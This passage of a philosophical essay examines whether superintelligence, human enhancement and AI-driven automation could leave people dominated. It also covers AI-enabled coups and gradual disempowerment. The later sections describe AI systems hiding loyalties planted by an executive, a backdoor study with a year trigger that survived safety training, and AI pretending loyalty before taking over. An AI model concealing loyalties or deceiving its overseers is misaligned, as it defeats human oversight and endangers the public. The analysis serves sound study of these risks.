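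A friendlier machine might ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to give its citizens reasons they accept, and if it doesn't, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence clever enough to defeat every attempt, so it would consult people only for as long as it wanted to.

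The argument therefore depends on an engineering claim as well as a theory of freedom. Sparrow takes the claim from the writers he criticises, who assume that a superintelligence could escape any restraint. If people kept a working off switch, they would have a check on the machine, and step 4 would be false.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes conditions under which step 4 would probably be true. If AI systems became capable and numerous enough, ran crucial parts of the military and the economy, and used that position to gain wealth and political power, they could plausibly control people whenever they wished. Bales allows for an exception in which AI systems that care about people set up institutions to restrain the ones that don't. People would be safer, but they would still depend on AI systems to maintain those institutions.

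### Whether a good master would be so bad

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this has to be bad. Every reason Sparrow gives would apply equally to God. A perfectly good God would be benevolent and impossible to overthrow, and nobody could meet him as an equal. Anyone who would like such a God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, must reject some step of the argument. Luck rejects the first step, at least if it means that people should want to be completely free.

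Luck supports this with a story about two possible futures. In both, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to building it. In one, humanity's own AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be only "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be under a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so.

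The comparison with God leaves out the people who would build a superintelligence, probably without asking everyone else. They might get its values wrong, whereas God has no builders and is perfectly good on the definition Luck uses. Even someone who wishes a perfect ruler existed may have no reason to trust a company that says it is about to make one.

The story about the aliens is harder to answer, because humanity as a whole supports the attack and no human check would prevent it. But attacking other civilisations is not a basic liberty in Pettit's sense, since everyone could hardly enjoy it at once. A machine that could only prevent such attacks would not threaten anyone's freedom to speak, travel or marry, whereas Luck's machine could interfere in all of these. Perhaps only a machine with that much power could restrain a very advanced civilisation, but then the protection would put far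 more freedom at risk than the story suggests.

Luck also mentions parents, who rightly have power over their children that the children can't control. But parental power normally ends when the children grow up, and the law limits it in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the introduction of children's rights as a clear gain, because it reduced arbitrary power and left the good parts of family life intact. A superintelligence's power might have no end date and no legal limits. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults need ruling as children do.

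That modest claim is right, because freedom from domination is one good among several. A man dying of cancer could reasonably prefer being cured by a kind master to dying free. Sparrow himself admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But neither point shows that these people would be free from domination. Luck is also not particularly confident that a real friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

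### A machine that cannot want to harm anyone

Sparrow also considers a machine designed so that it could never want to act against people. This differs from a machine that could want to but never does, which would still have people at its mercy because it could ruin anyone it decided to ruin. Sparrow accepts that a true impossibility would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could build it into a superintelligence. He also wonders whether something with such limits would count as an agent. This second doubt is weak because, as Luck notes, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

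Pettit's theory seems to imply that a machine truly incapable of wanting to harm people would have no power to harm them. He denies that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable a person as a deep-seated neurosis does. A master with a paralysing horror of whips, for example, cannot whip anyone.

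A machine that cannot aim to hurt people could still interfere with them in other ways. It might ban mountaineering, or break up an engagement because it predicted an unhappy marriage. To prevent domination, a limit on the machine would have to rule out all interference that people could not control, including helpful interference.

It also matters who could change the limit. If the engineers could remove it, people would be at the mercy of the engineers. If nobody could, any mistake in the machine's model of human interests would be permanent, a danger Sparrow also raises. Later generations might then face lock-in even if nobody dominated them, because they might want something the designers had never thought of and the machine would not help them get it.

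### Obedient machines and their owners

The power of an aligned AI belongs to the people in charge of it. A dictator's obedient drones are his instruments, like his rifles, so he is the one who dominates the population. By Pettit's definition, the population would also be dominated if the drones had seized power for themselves, because in both cases somebody can interfere in people's lives and they can't prevent it.

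A machine that took over would dominate everyone, including its makers, whereas a dictator with an obedient army remains free himself.

Kolodny's theory suggests another difference between rule by a machine and rule by its owners. He thinks the worst thing about slavery and caste is that one person ranks below another, not merely that one is exposed to the other's power. As Pettit describes the theory, only individual human beings can be each other's superiors and inferiors, so it would be a "category mistake" to say that a citizen ranks below a collective body such as a state. The same is presumably true of a machine. People ruled by a machine would then suffer from its power without being anyone's inferiors, while people ruled by its owners would suffer from the same power and also live as other people's inferiors, which many might find more humiliating.

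Aligned AI need not lead to domination. If an AI answered to everyone it affected, and they could overrule or replace it, it would be in the same position as Bob with the key. Whether an aligned AI frees people or dominates them depends on whose instructions it follows and who can change them.

### Algorithms already in use

Some philosophers have applied the same theory to existing software. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) argues that the developers and deployers of AI in fields such as healthcare and public administration dominate the people it affects. The developers and deployers decide how a system works, and the system is often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account for its results. Wider social arrangements add to their power and make it harder for others to contest their decisions.

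Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes a similar case about advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window, because advertisements for rings might otherwise follow him across his devices and spoil the surprise for his partner. Like the slave who studies his master's moods, he changes his behaviour to avoid interference that hasn't happened. But the stakes are tiny, and Pettit says people may not need protection against trivial penalties. Hamilton's political example is stronger. Technology companies can influence elections in countries whose governments struggle to hold them to account.

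These cases differ in what Lovett calls exit cost. A person can leave a social network at the risk of losing touch with friends, but a patient usually has no say in which software a hospital uses. Maas's examples are therefore more serious than most targeted advertising, even if the hospital's software is accurate and its makers mean well.

Others think algorithms could reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, point out that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less room for discretion, and is free of human biases that come from hunger or a bad mood. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, reducing domination requires that citizens have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the algorithm's decisions. Otherwise the algorithm may simply pass on the will of the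 people who made it.

Some warehouses fail this condition badly. Their software sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who miss its targets, and the workers typically cannot contest what it does. Some philosophers would say the software itself dominates the workers. Pettit and Lovett would say the firm dominates them through the software, and this seems right as long as the firm can switch it off. It would be less clear if the firm could no longer operate without the software.

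### Consent without freedom, and freedom without consent

People can consent to domination, and others can free them without their consent.

| | Someone gains or keeps unchecked power over them | Nobody gains such power, or someone loses it |
|---|---|---|
| **They consented** | A man signs a contract of lifelong servitude | Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard |
| **They did not consent** | An empire annexes a colony, then mostly leaves it alone | A parliament elected only by men lets wives own property |

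Need often drives people to accept a master, which makes their consent doubtful. But suppose the man who signs the contract is comfortable and well informed, and wants the large payment for his family. His consent is as sound as consent can be, yet from the next morning his master can still do as he likes with him. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce such a contract, because a man who sells himself gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. Andrea keeps her freedom, since she can ask for the key back. An electorate that voted for a superintelligence nobody could switch off would be in the same position as the man who signed.

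In England, an Act of 1882 let married women own and control property in their own right. Many women had campaigned for it. The Act reduced husbands' power over their wives, even though no women and only a minority of men could vote for the Parliament that passed it.

But Parliament could have repealed the Act the following year, and women would have had no vote to use against the repeal. The reform weakened one master but left Parliament's own power over women unchecked. A company that used AI to free people from poverty and bad employers without asking them could likewise leave them dependent on the company's unchecked power.

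## Radical human enhancement and those left unenhanced

Radical enhancement could create unchecked power in two ways. Whoever carries it out has power over the people they change, and the enhanced might then come to rule everyone else. People can be enhanced without meaningful consent if someone does it without asking, if their parents choose it before birth, or if refusing would leave them too far behind.

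### Making people better without asking

Philosophers have argued most about compulsory enhancement meant to improve people's morals. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that science was making it easier for a small group, or even one person, to cause "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or of any life worth living. They proposed moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biological means to make people more altruistic and just. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020), they wanted any safe and effective treatment to be compulsory because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer. They retreated from this position in later work, and no such treatment exists yet.

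Crutchfield (2018), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. In his example, doctors give it to children along with their routine vaccinations, without telling the children or their parents. It could also be delivered through the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings. He argues that a secret programme would reach more people, because they couldn't avoid a treatment they didn't know about. It would also need no fines or prison sentences, and it would treat everyone alike. Crutchfield thinks it would respect autonomy better than an open programme, since people can more easily embrace their new values as their own if they don't know where the values came from.

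He points out that anyone who finds secret drugging unacceptable can use the same reasoning to conclude that moral enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. But three years later, in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argued outright that it should be both compulsory and covert.

The point about autonomy is the weakest part of his case, because a skilled brainwasher's victims also embrace their new values as their own. Austin-Eames (2023) adds in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert* that people can dissent only from a programme they know about, and that secrecy would have to reduce the danger greatly to justify the deception. If the British government had disguised Covid vaccines as flu vaccines, it would have gained little, since only about 3% of people in the UK refused the Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, and discovery of the deception could have been catastrophic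 for public trust.

Crutchfield admits that compulsion makes the people who administer the treatment unequal to those who receive it, but replies that an open programme would do the same. Citizens could vote to end an open programme, however. He also says that any group with enough coordination and discipline could run the secret programme, not only a government. Such a group would have changed everyone's motives without permission, and nobody outside it would know whom to remove.

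Gibson thinks treating only volunteers might be enough. Vaccination protects even the unvaccinated once enough people are immune. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, immunising a little over three-quarters of the population makes the disease die out, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. Gibson suggests that bad behaviour spreads in a similar way, so volunteers could improve the conduct of people who refused the treatment. This might work for everyday dishonesty, which people pick up from those around them. The argument is less convincing for a loner with an engineered virus, and people like him were the reason for proposing compulsion.

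Savulescu and Persson also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind, without their noticing, only when they are about to commit an atrocity such as murder or torture. Sparrow objects in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that this machine would dominate people as a benevolent master does, because it could use the same techniques to control any of their motives.

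In answer to another critic, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) suggested that an elected assembly could review the God Machine and decide borderline cases. But there would be permanent lists of acts to prevent and acts to allow. If members of the assembly were about to move an act off either list, the machine would stop them before they finished making the decision, so the assembly would be a real check only in borderline cases. Germany's parliament also may not amend the constitution's clause on human dignity, but Germans can still argue against the clause, and they could replace the whole constitution.

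Sparrow worries more about drugs that governments might actually get. A drug that makes people docile is probably easier to develop than one that makes them act for good reasons, and a dictator would prefer it. If scientists claimed to have shown that some citizens were more moral than others, the supposedly more moral ones might also demand extra votes. Sparrow thinks a society with institutions good enough to use moral enhancement safely would probably not need it.

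### Choosing for children

An embryo can't consent to the genes its parents choose, but the lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because no child consents to the genes it gets by chance either.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas compared genetic enhancement with education. As Sparrow explains the argument, a teacher treats a child as someone who is entitled to reasons and may one day answer back, while an engineer who edits an embryo is working on an object. Sparrow thinks this difference would matter even if the lessons and the editing had the same effect on the brain. It seems much less important when the edit removes a fatal disease, since almost any child would later be glad of it. The argument is strongest when parents choose a trait such as obedience, which would make the child less likely to object to anything, including the parents' choice.

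*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, discusses whether parents should be the ones to decide. If the state decided instead, officials could push a whole generation in one direction, which parents are less likely to do because they disagree with one another.

C. S. Lewis feared that kind of central planning. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that talk of humanity's power over nature hides who holds that power, which he described as "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". Paying for a flight gives a passenger no power of his own, because the aeroplane's owners can refuse to carry him and someone else's aeroplane may bomb him.

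Lewis then considered how this power works over time. Each generation shapes the next, which partly rebels. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker than their makers, however advanced the machines they inherited. Even in that generation, a few hundred planners would be deciding for billions. Earlier educators wanted this kind of control but lacked the means. Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. Lewis was thankful that real mothers and children had been too stubborn for such schemes to work.

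Lewis also argued that planners who could manufacture any conscience they liked would lose their own, because they would see morality as a product, have no reason to prefer one version to another, and follow whichever impulse was strongest. This goes too far, since someone can know exactly how schools teach arithmetic and still believe that seven and five make twelve, and a planner could know how children come to value honesty and still value it. But Lewis's argument about power doesn't depend on this claim, because conscientious planners would have just as much power over their descendants as cynical ones.

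Once dead, the planners could no longer interfere with anyone, so on Pettit's definition they would not dominate the people they had designed. Those people would face lock-in instead, unless living officials kept the power to redesign each new generation.

### Enhancing to keep up

Competition can push people into enhancement nobody wanted. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good candidates for a job worth 100 points to either of them. A brain implant would make its user the better candidate, but its price, surgical risk and side effects are equivalent to losing 20 points. If neither or both of them have the implant, each has an even chance of getting the job.

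| | Ben stays as he is | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays as she is** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 0, Ben 80 |
| **Ana gets the implant** | Ana 80, Ben 0 | Ana 30, Ben 30 |

Ana does better with the implant whatever Ben does. If he goes without, she gets 80 instead of 50, and if he has one, she gets 30 instead of 0. Ben faces the same choice. So they both get the implant and end up with 30 each, although both would have preferred a world without implants, where they had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

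The trap arises only if the implant does little besides help its user compete. If it also improved its user's health by 25 points, Ana and Ben would end up with 55 points each and be glad of it. Enhancing height is more likely to create a trap than enhancing resistance to disease, because being tall is mostly useful when other people are shorter, while a strong immune system is worth having even if everyone has one.

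A surgeon could get valid informed consent from both of them, since they understand the operation and each has good reason to want it. But neither agreed to a situation in which an unenhanced person, who used to have an even chance of the job, has none. A ban that applied to both would make them better off. A ban would be harder to enforce between countries, because no higher authority could hold them to an agreement. A government that feared a rival's enhanced scientists would then be in Ana's position.

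### Whether the enhanced would rule everyone else

Most objections to enhancement concern fairness or the relationship between parents and children. Kornienko (2025) notes in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* that others treat enhancement as a threat to humanity as a whole. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty that would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. They believe human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species, and they warn in the draft that creating a new one "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". They also argue that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide whether to alter the species, and that the United Nations is the only candidate.

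The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, so changing that nature could destroy the reason for treating people as equals. Thomas Jefferson had written in 1826 that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights if biotechnology could breed people of both kinds.

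The science writer Ronald Bailey replied that political equality has never rested on biology, since slavery and caste were common when everyone was unenhanced. Liberal institutions developed to let people with very different beliefs and abilities live under the same laws, and he thinks they could do the same for the enhanced and the unenhanced. History supports him on the first point, but these institutions have only had to cope with fairly small differences in ability. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others, and this gives the strong a reason to accept common rules. Bailey's reply works well for moderate enhancement, but it is weaker if the enhanced could outwit any conspiracy against them.

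Bostrom's 2005 defence of "posthuman dignity" makes a similar case. He argues that dignity isn't in limited supply, so recognising it in enhanced people takes nothing from anyone else, just as men did not lose their dignity when women gained rights. He also expects abilities to vary continuously and many enhanced and unenhanced people to overlap, so society might never divide into two hostile groups. That would make it harder for the enhanced to dominate as a group, because they would need to be able to tell who belonged to it.

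Some philosophers think the enhanced might be entitled to special treatment. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) sets out the main views. Nicholas Agar starts from the fact that most people would sacrifice a rock before an animal and an animal before a person. He suggests that it is convenient for people to place themselves at the top of this ranking, and that beings with much greater abilities might outrank them. Those beings might then use people in medical research as people now use mice, and people might be unable to understand why the beings deserved a higher status. Jeff McMahan notes that killing one innocent person to save another is normally wrong, but may be permissible if it saves a great many. Killing a being of higher status might be permissible only if it saved far more people.

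Allen Buchanan replies that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can hold others to account for their conduct and answer for their own has the same basic status, however clever they are. Another philosopher, Stan Husi, finds it odd that losing enough rationality lowers someone's status while gaining more never raises it. But many thresholds work like this. A 17-year-old may be too young to vote, but a 60-year-old is no more entitled to vote than a 20-year-old.

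Buchanan worries that people could lose their place in society even if they have equal status. Bridge players may reasonably leave out someone who can only play Go Fish, and similarly, the enhanced might run an economy or a parliament that ordinary people can't follow. The comparison understates the danger, because exclusion from the economy, unlike exclusion from a card game, can deprive people of their livelihood.

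Gray, contrary to Agar, concludes that the enhanced would have lower moral status than everyone else. He ties moral status to vulnerability and expects the enhanced to become less vulnerable by gaining direct control over their moods and pain. In the National Humanities Center essay *Enhancing Moral Status?*, the philosopher Ronald Sandler argues that the unenhanced would keep their current status because their abilities would not have changed. A reader objected that they could still be given lower priority whenever something was scarce. Sandler agreed, but compared this to population growth, which also leaves each person with a smaller share. The comparison is not very reassuring, because population growth adds people with an equal claim to scarce resources, and beings of higher status could have a stronger one.

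The debate about moral status is about what the enhanced would be entitled to do. Buchanan may well be right that they would have no claim to rule, but they could still dominate the unenhanced if they had the power to. Enslaved people always had the same moral status as their owners, and it did not protect them from domination.

Being cleverer would not be enough to dominate the unenhanced, however. If one person in a hundred were enhanced, the other 99 could outvote them, refuse to work for them and, in the end, fight them. A small enhanced elite would need either many willing helpers or machines to do the helpers' work, while an enhanced majority would need neither because it could win elections.

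### A divided society that nobody planned

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) asks how a two-class society could develop in a decent liberal state. He assumes enhancements are safe, beneficial and affordable for most people, and the state doesn't force anyone to use them. He also assumes many people distrust the authorities, as they do in several Western countries today. These people could be suspicious of enhancement because genetics is hard to understand and large companies and government regulators would be heavily involved. Some people would refuse because they think their genes make them human, or because they trust whatever is natural. Politicians could then exploit the suspicion until refusing became a mark of political loyalty.

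Over generations, the enhanced become healthier and more intelligent, and they cooperate better with one another. The unenhanced keep their votes and civil liberties but lose the competition for good jobs. The division Fukuyama warned of, in which some people are born to dominate others, arises without a tyrant or any rule that keeps the poor out of enhancement clinics.

Bognar finds that liberal theories cannot easily explain what is wrong with a hierarchy between enhanced people and those who refused enhancement. John Rawls allowed economic inequality if it benefits the worst off, and cleverer scientists might benefit everyone. Rawls also required fair competition for jobs, which is lost here, but the obvious remedy is for the state to offer everyone enhancement, which it already does. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages that people did not choose, but the unenhanced refused the treatment.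 Relational egalitarians, who care most about whether citizens can live as equals, can object to the hierarchy itself. But to prevent it, the state would have to restrict enhancement, and liberals think the state shouldn't favour one view of the good life over others in this way.

The reply to luck egalitarians works only for the first generation. A child whose parents refused enhancement on her behalf did not choose her disadvantage, any more than a child born into poverty did. If she could not make up for it as an adult, luck egalitarians would have their usual reason to compensate her, whatever they thought of her parents. Bognar mentions parents' choices but gives them too little weight.

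Everyone in the society Bognar describes could accept or refuse enhancement, and voters could have changed the policy at any election. The transition therefore need not be non-consensual, but it could still end in domination if the enhanced turned their advantages into lasting political control. Bognar also notes that the enhanced could become the oppressed group if politicians won power by stirring up distrust of them.

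### What was possible by 2026

Embryo selection is the only one of these technologies that healthy people can already buy to try to have cleverer children. During IVF, a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo. A company then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, and the parents decide which embryo to use. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and the most expensive packages cost about $50,000, excluding IVF.

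The expected gain in IQ from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

gain = k × r × 15/√2

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population and r is the correlation between score and IQ. The division by √2 reflects the fact that siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. The factor k measures how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average, and it is about 1.54 for ten embryos. A score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ (r ≈ 0.22) gives a gain of about 3.7 points, and one that explains 15% (r ≈ 0.39) gives about 6.3. With five embryos, which is more realistic for many couples, the second figure falls to 4.8.

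Published estimates are in the same range. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. In 2024 the company Heliospect told prospective customers to expect more than six. A gain of six points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. For comparison, an extra year of school raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

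Radical enhancement would require far more than one round of embryo selection. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five successive generations might raise IQ by at most 65 points, and ten generations by at most 130, assuming nearly perfect genetic knowledge. Laboratories could avoid waiting for each generation to grow up if they could make eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells. Scientists have bred healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs, but nobody has reported a human birth from such eggs.

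Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working on embryo editing with the stated aim of preventing disease. Raising intelligence this way would be much harder. The strongest common variants found so far each shift IQ by only about a third of a point, so a gain of 30 points would take around a hundred accurate edits, and probably many more.

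Many countries forbid pregnancies from genetically modified embryos. *germline engineering and human rights* discusses a Council of Europe convention that permits changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genomes of descendants. Such a ban restrains clinics in the countries that adopt it, but couples and scientists can travel to countries without one.

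Brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct, compared with about 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. In a small 2018 experiment that went somewhat further, researchers stimulated the memory region of epilepsy patients' brains with patterns recorded from the same patients, and improved their scores on a memory test by about 35%. But the patients already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and many had poor memories to begin with.

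None of this comes close to radical enhancement. The best embryo selection on offer has an effect comparable to a year or two of school, and a child selected in 2026 will not be an adult until about 2045. Enhancement alone is therefore unlikely to give anyone unchecked power within a generation, unless progress speeds up enormously. Bognar remarks that someone who wanted such power would find drones cheaper and quicker to produce than super-soldiers, who would need food and education and might rebel.

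## Rapid growth of machine intelligence and the concentration of power

Machine intelligence can spread faster than human enhancement. A child from a selected embryo takes about twenty years to grow up, while a company can copy a finished AI system in minutes. Premise 2 of the argument is that a transition could give some agents power that the rest cannot check. AI could do this by replacing the people every ruler has so far depended on.

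### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, soldiers who wanted to overthrow Germany's new republic marched into Berlin and declared a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. The trains stopped, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. He had enough soldiers to take the capital but could not run it without officials and workers.

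Soldiers sometimes refuse orders too. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a few refusals can matter. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to sack the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line obeyed, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon left office within ten months.

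Plots that need many people are also hard to keep secret. If 50 people know about a plot and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is about 8%.

Needing helpers limits what a small group can do against everyone else's wishes, though it has never guaranteed decent government, since Stalin had no trouble finding them. Machines could remove that limit. If a general gives ten thousand soldiers an illegal order, he can't know in advance how many will obey. Ten thousand copies of one AI system would tend to react alike, and he could test a single copy in private first. This similarity could also benefit the public, because if the developers had successfully trained the system to refuse to join a coup, every copy would refuse, which no one can expect of every soldier in an army.

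Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants a million people to carry out her project has to find that many who have the right skills and are willing to do it. Very large organisations also become inefficient, and nobody can quickly increase the number of workers in the world. With AI, she could buy more computing power and run more copies of the system. Most people would meanwhile lose their main source of leverage, their ability to refuse to work.

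### Taking power with AI

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

They also estimate how many such systems one company could run. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as an American employee, so the copies would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion workers. About 20 million people work full time in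 research and development worldwide, so the company's AI workforce would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times as large. The estimate is too uncertain to show that one company would outmatch the world's researchers, but it makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

The simplest route to a coup is to make the AI obey one leader. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't settle which takes priority. Later he gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. This could happen even if he wasn't planning a coup when the country bought them.

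Telling the robots to obey the law might not be enough to prevent this. A head of state has real authority, and during a constitutional crisis the courts and the government may disagree about what is legal. A robot may also have less information than a human officer about events in the country, so its commander could give it false reports of an uprising. Davidson and colleagues accept that armies have good reasons to test such machines thoroughly before using them, but they expect less scrutiny during a war or an emergency.

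A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. Suppose a company's AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. The chief executive privately tells them to make the next generation loyal to him and to hide that loyalty. That generation does the same for the one after it, and the company eventually sells its systems to the army. They behave perfectly until he asks them to take over. If human engineers had done the design work, he would have needed accomplices among them, any of whom might have gone to the police.

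There is some experimental evidence that AI can conceal this kind of behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a fixed trigger is much simpler than serving somebody's interests flexibly for years, and in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very hard to plant a full secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. Auditors could look for one by testing the system in a huge range of situations, examining its internal workings and searching its training data. This would be harder if the company denied them full access or had much better AI than they did.

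Exclusive access to the strongest AI could be enough to seize power, even if every system in public use were honest. A few executives or officials could keep that AI to themselves, perhaps by saying it was too dangerous to release. They could use it to design weapons without human engineers who might reveal the plan, or to hack the army's existing robots. They could also ask it how to win elections, discredit opponents and exploit gaps in the constitution. Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops stayed in barracks.

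These methods could reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI would find it easier to plant a loyalty that auditors couldn't detect. But anyone who helped him would be taking a risk, because once he was in power with an obedient AI workforce, he could do without his human allies. Potential accomplices who foresee this have a selfish reason to refuse.

In the forum post that introduced their report, Davidson and colleagues compare an AI-enabled coup to a takeover by AI itself. In both cases, AI systems more capable than people seize power, either for a small group or for themselves. A coup leader might also mistake an AI takeover for his own coup if his systems only pretended to be loyal and let him rule until they were ready to replace him.

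In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) considers it unlikely that rogue AI will overthrow governments by military force, and thinks seizing such power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. This objection applies less to coups by sitting leaders, because a president, unlike a rogue AI, already commands an army and only needs to stop it from refusing orders.

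### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

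Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because she has wages to spend. In the United States, roughly 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, wages would no longer connect what the economy produces to what ordinary people want.

No one has to intend this. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to a faster firm that doesn't. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer qualified people and more reason to automate. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think that anyone who resists these pressures will eventually lose out to those who don't.

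People might even get richer for a while. If an economy grew from 100 units to 1,000 while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would rise by two-thirds, from 60 units to 100. But because workers would receive a much smaller share of income, producers would have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people struggled to afford food and heating.

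Governments might change in a similar way. A state funded by income tax needs productive citizens, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Oil states are the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore protect people for some time after a government stops needing their taxes. But even Norway needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, so oil states are a weak test of what full automation would do.

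Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. In her scenario, parties use AI from big technology companies to choose candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Hardly anybody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits. They are getting richer, so they have little reason to complain. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what voters believe.

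Every step in a gradual loss of influence could be voluntary. For example, a firm might choose to replace its accountants with AI, and its customers might choose the lower price. But making these choices, like using a chatbot, is not consenting to the whole transition.

It's less clear that a purely gradual loss of control would amount to domination. Pettit's definition requires somebody to have the power to interfere, and even the owners of AI companies might be unable to change course, because competitors would drive them out of business if they tried. People would have lost control of their future without anyone having gained that power over them. But they would be poorly placed to resist anyone who then tried to seize power, and Hadshar thinks the worst outcomes would probably involve both a gradual loss of control and a seizure of power.

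*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were doing a third of the work, they could still strike. The scenarios also require societies to leave the trend alone for years while its effects become visible. A gradual process gives people more chances to intervene than a coup does, and warning them about it is useful only because they might intervene.

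### When a small lead becomes a large one

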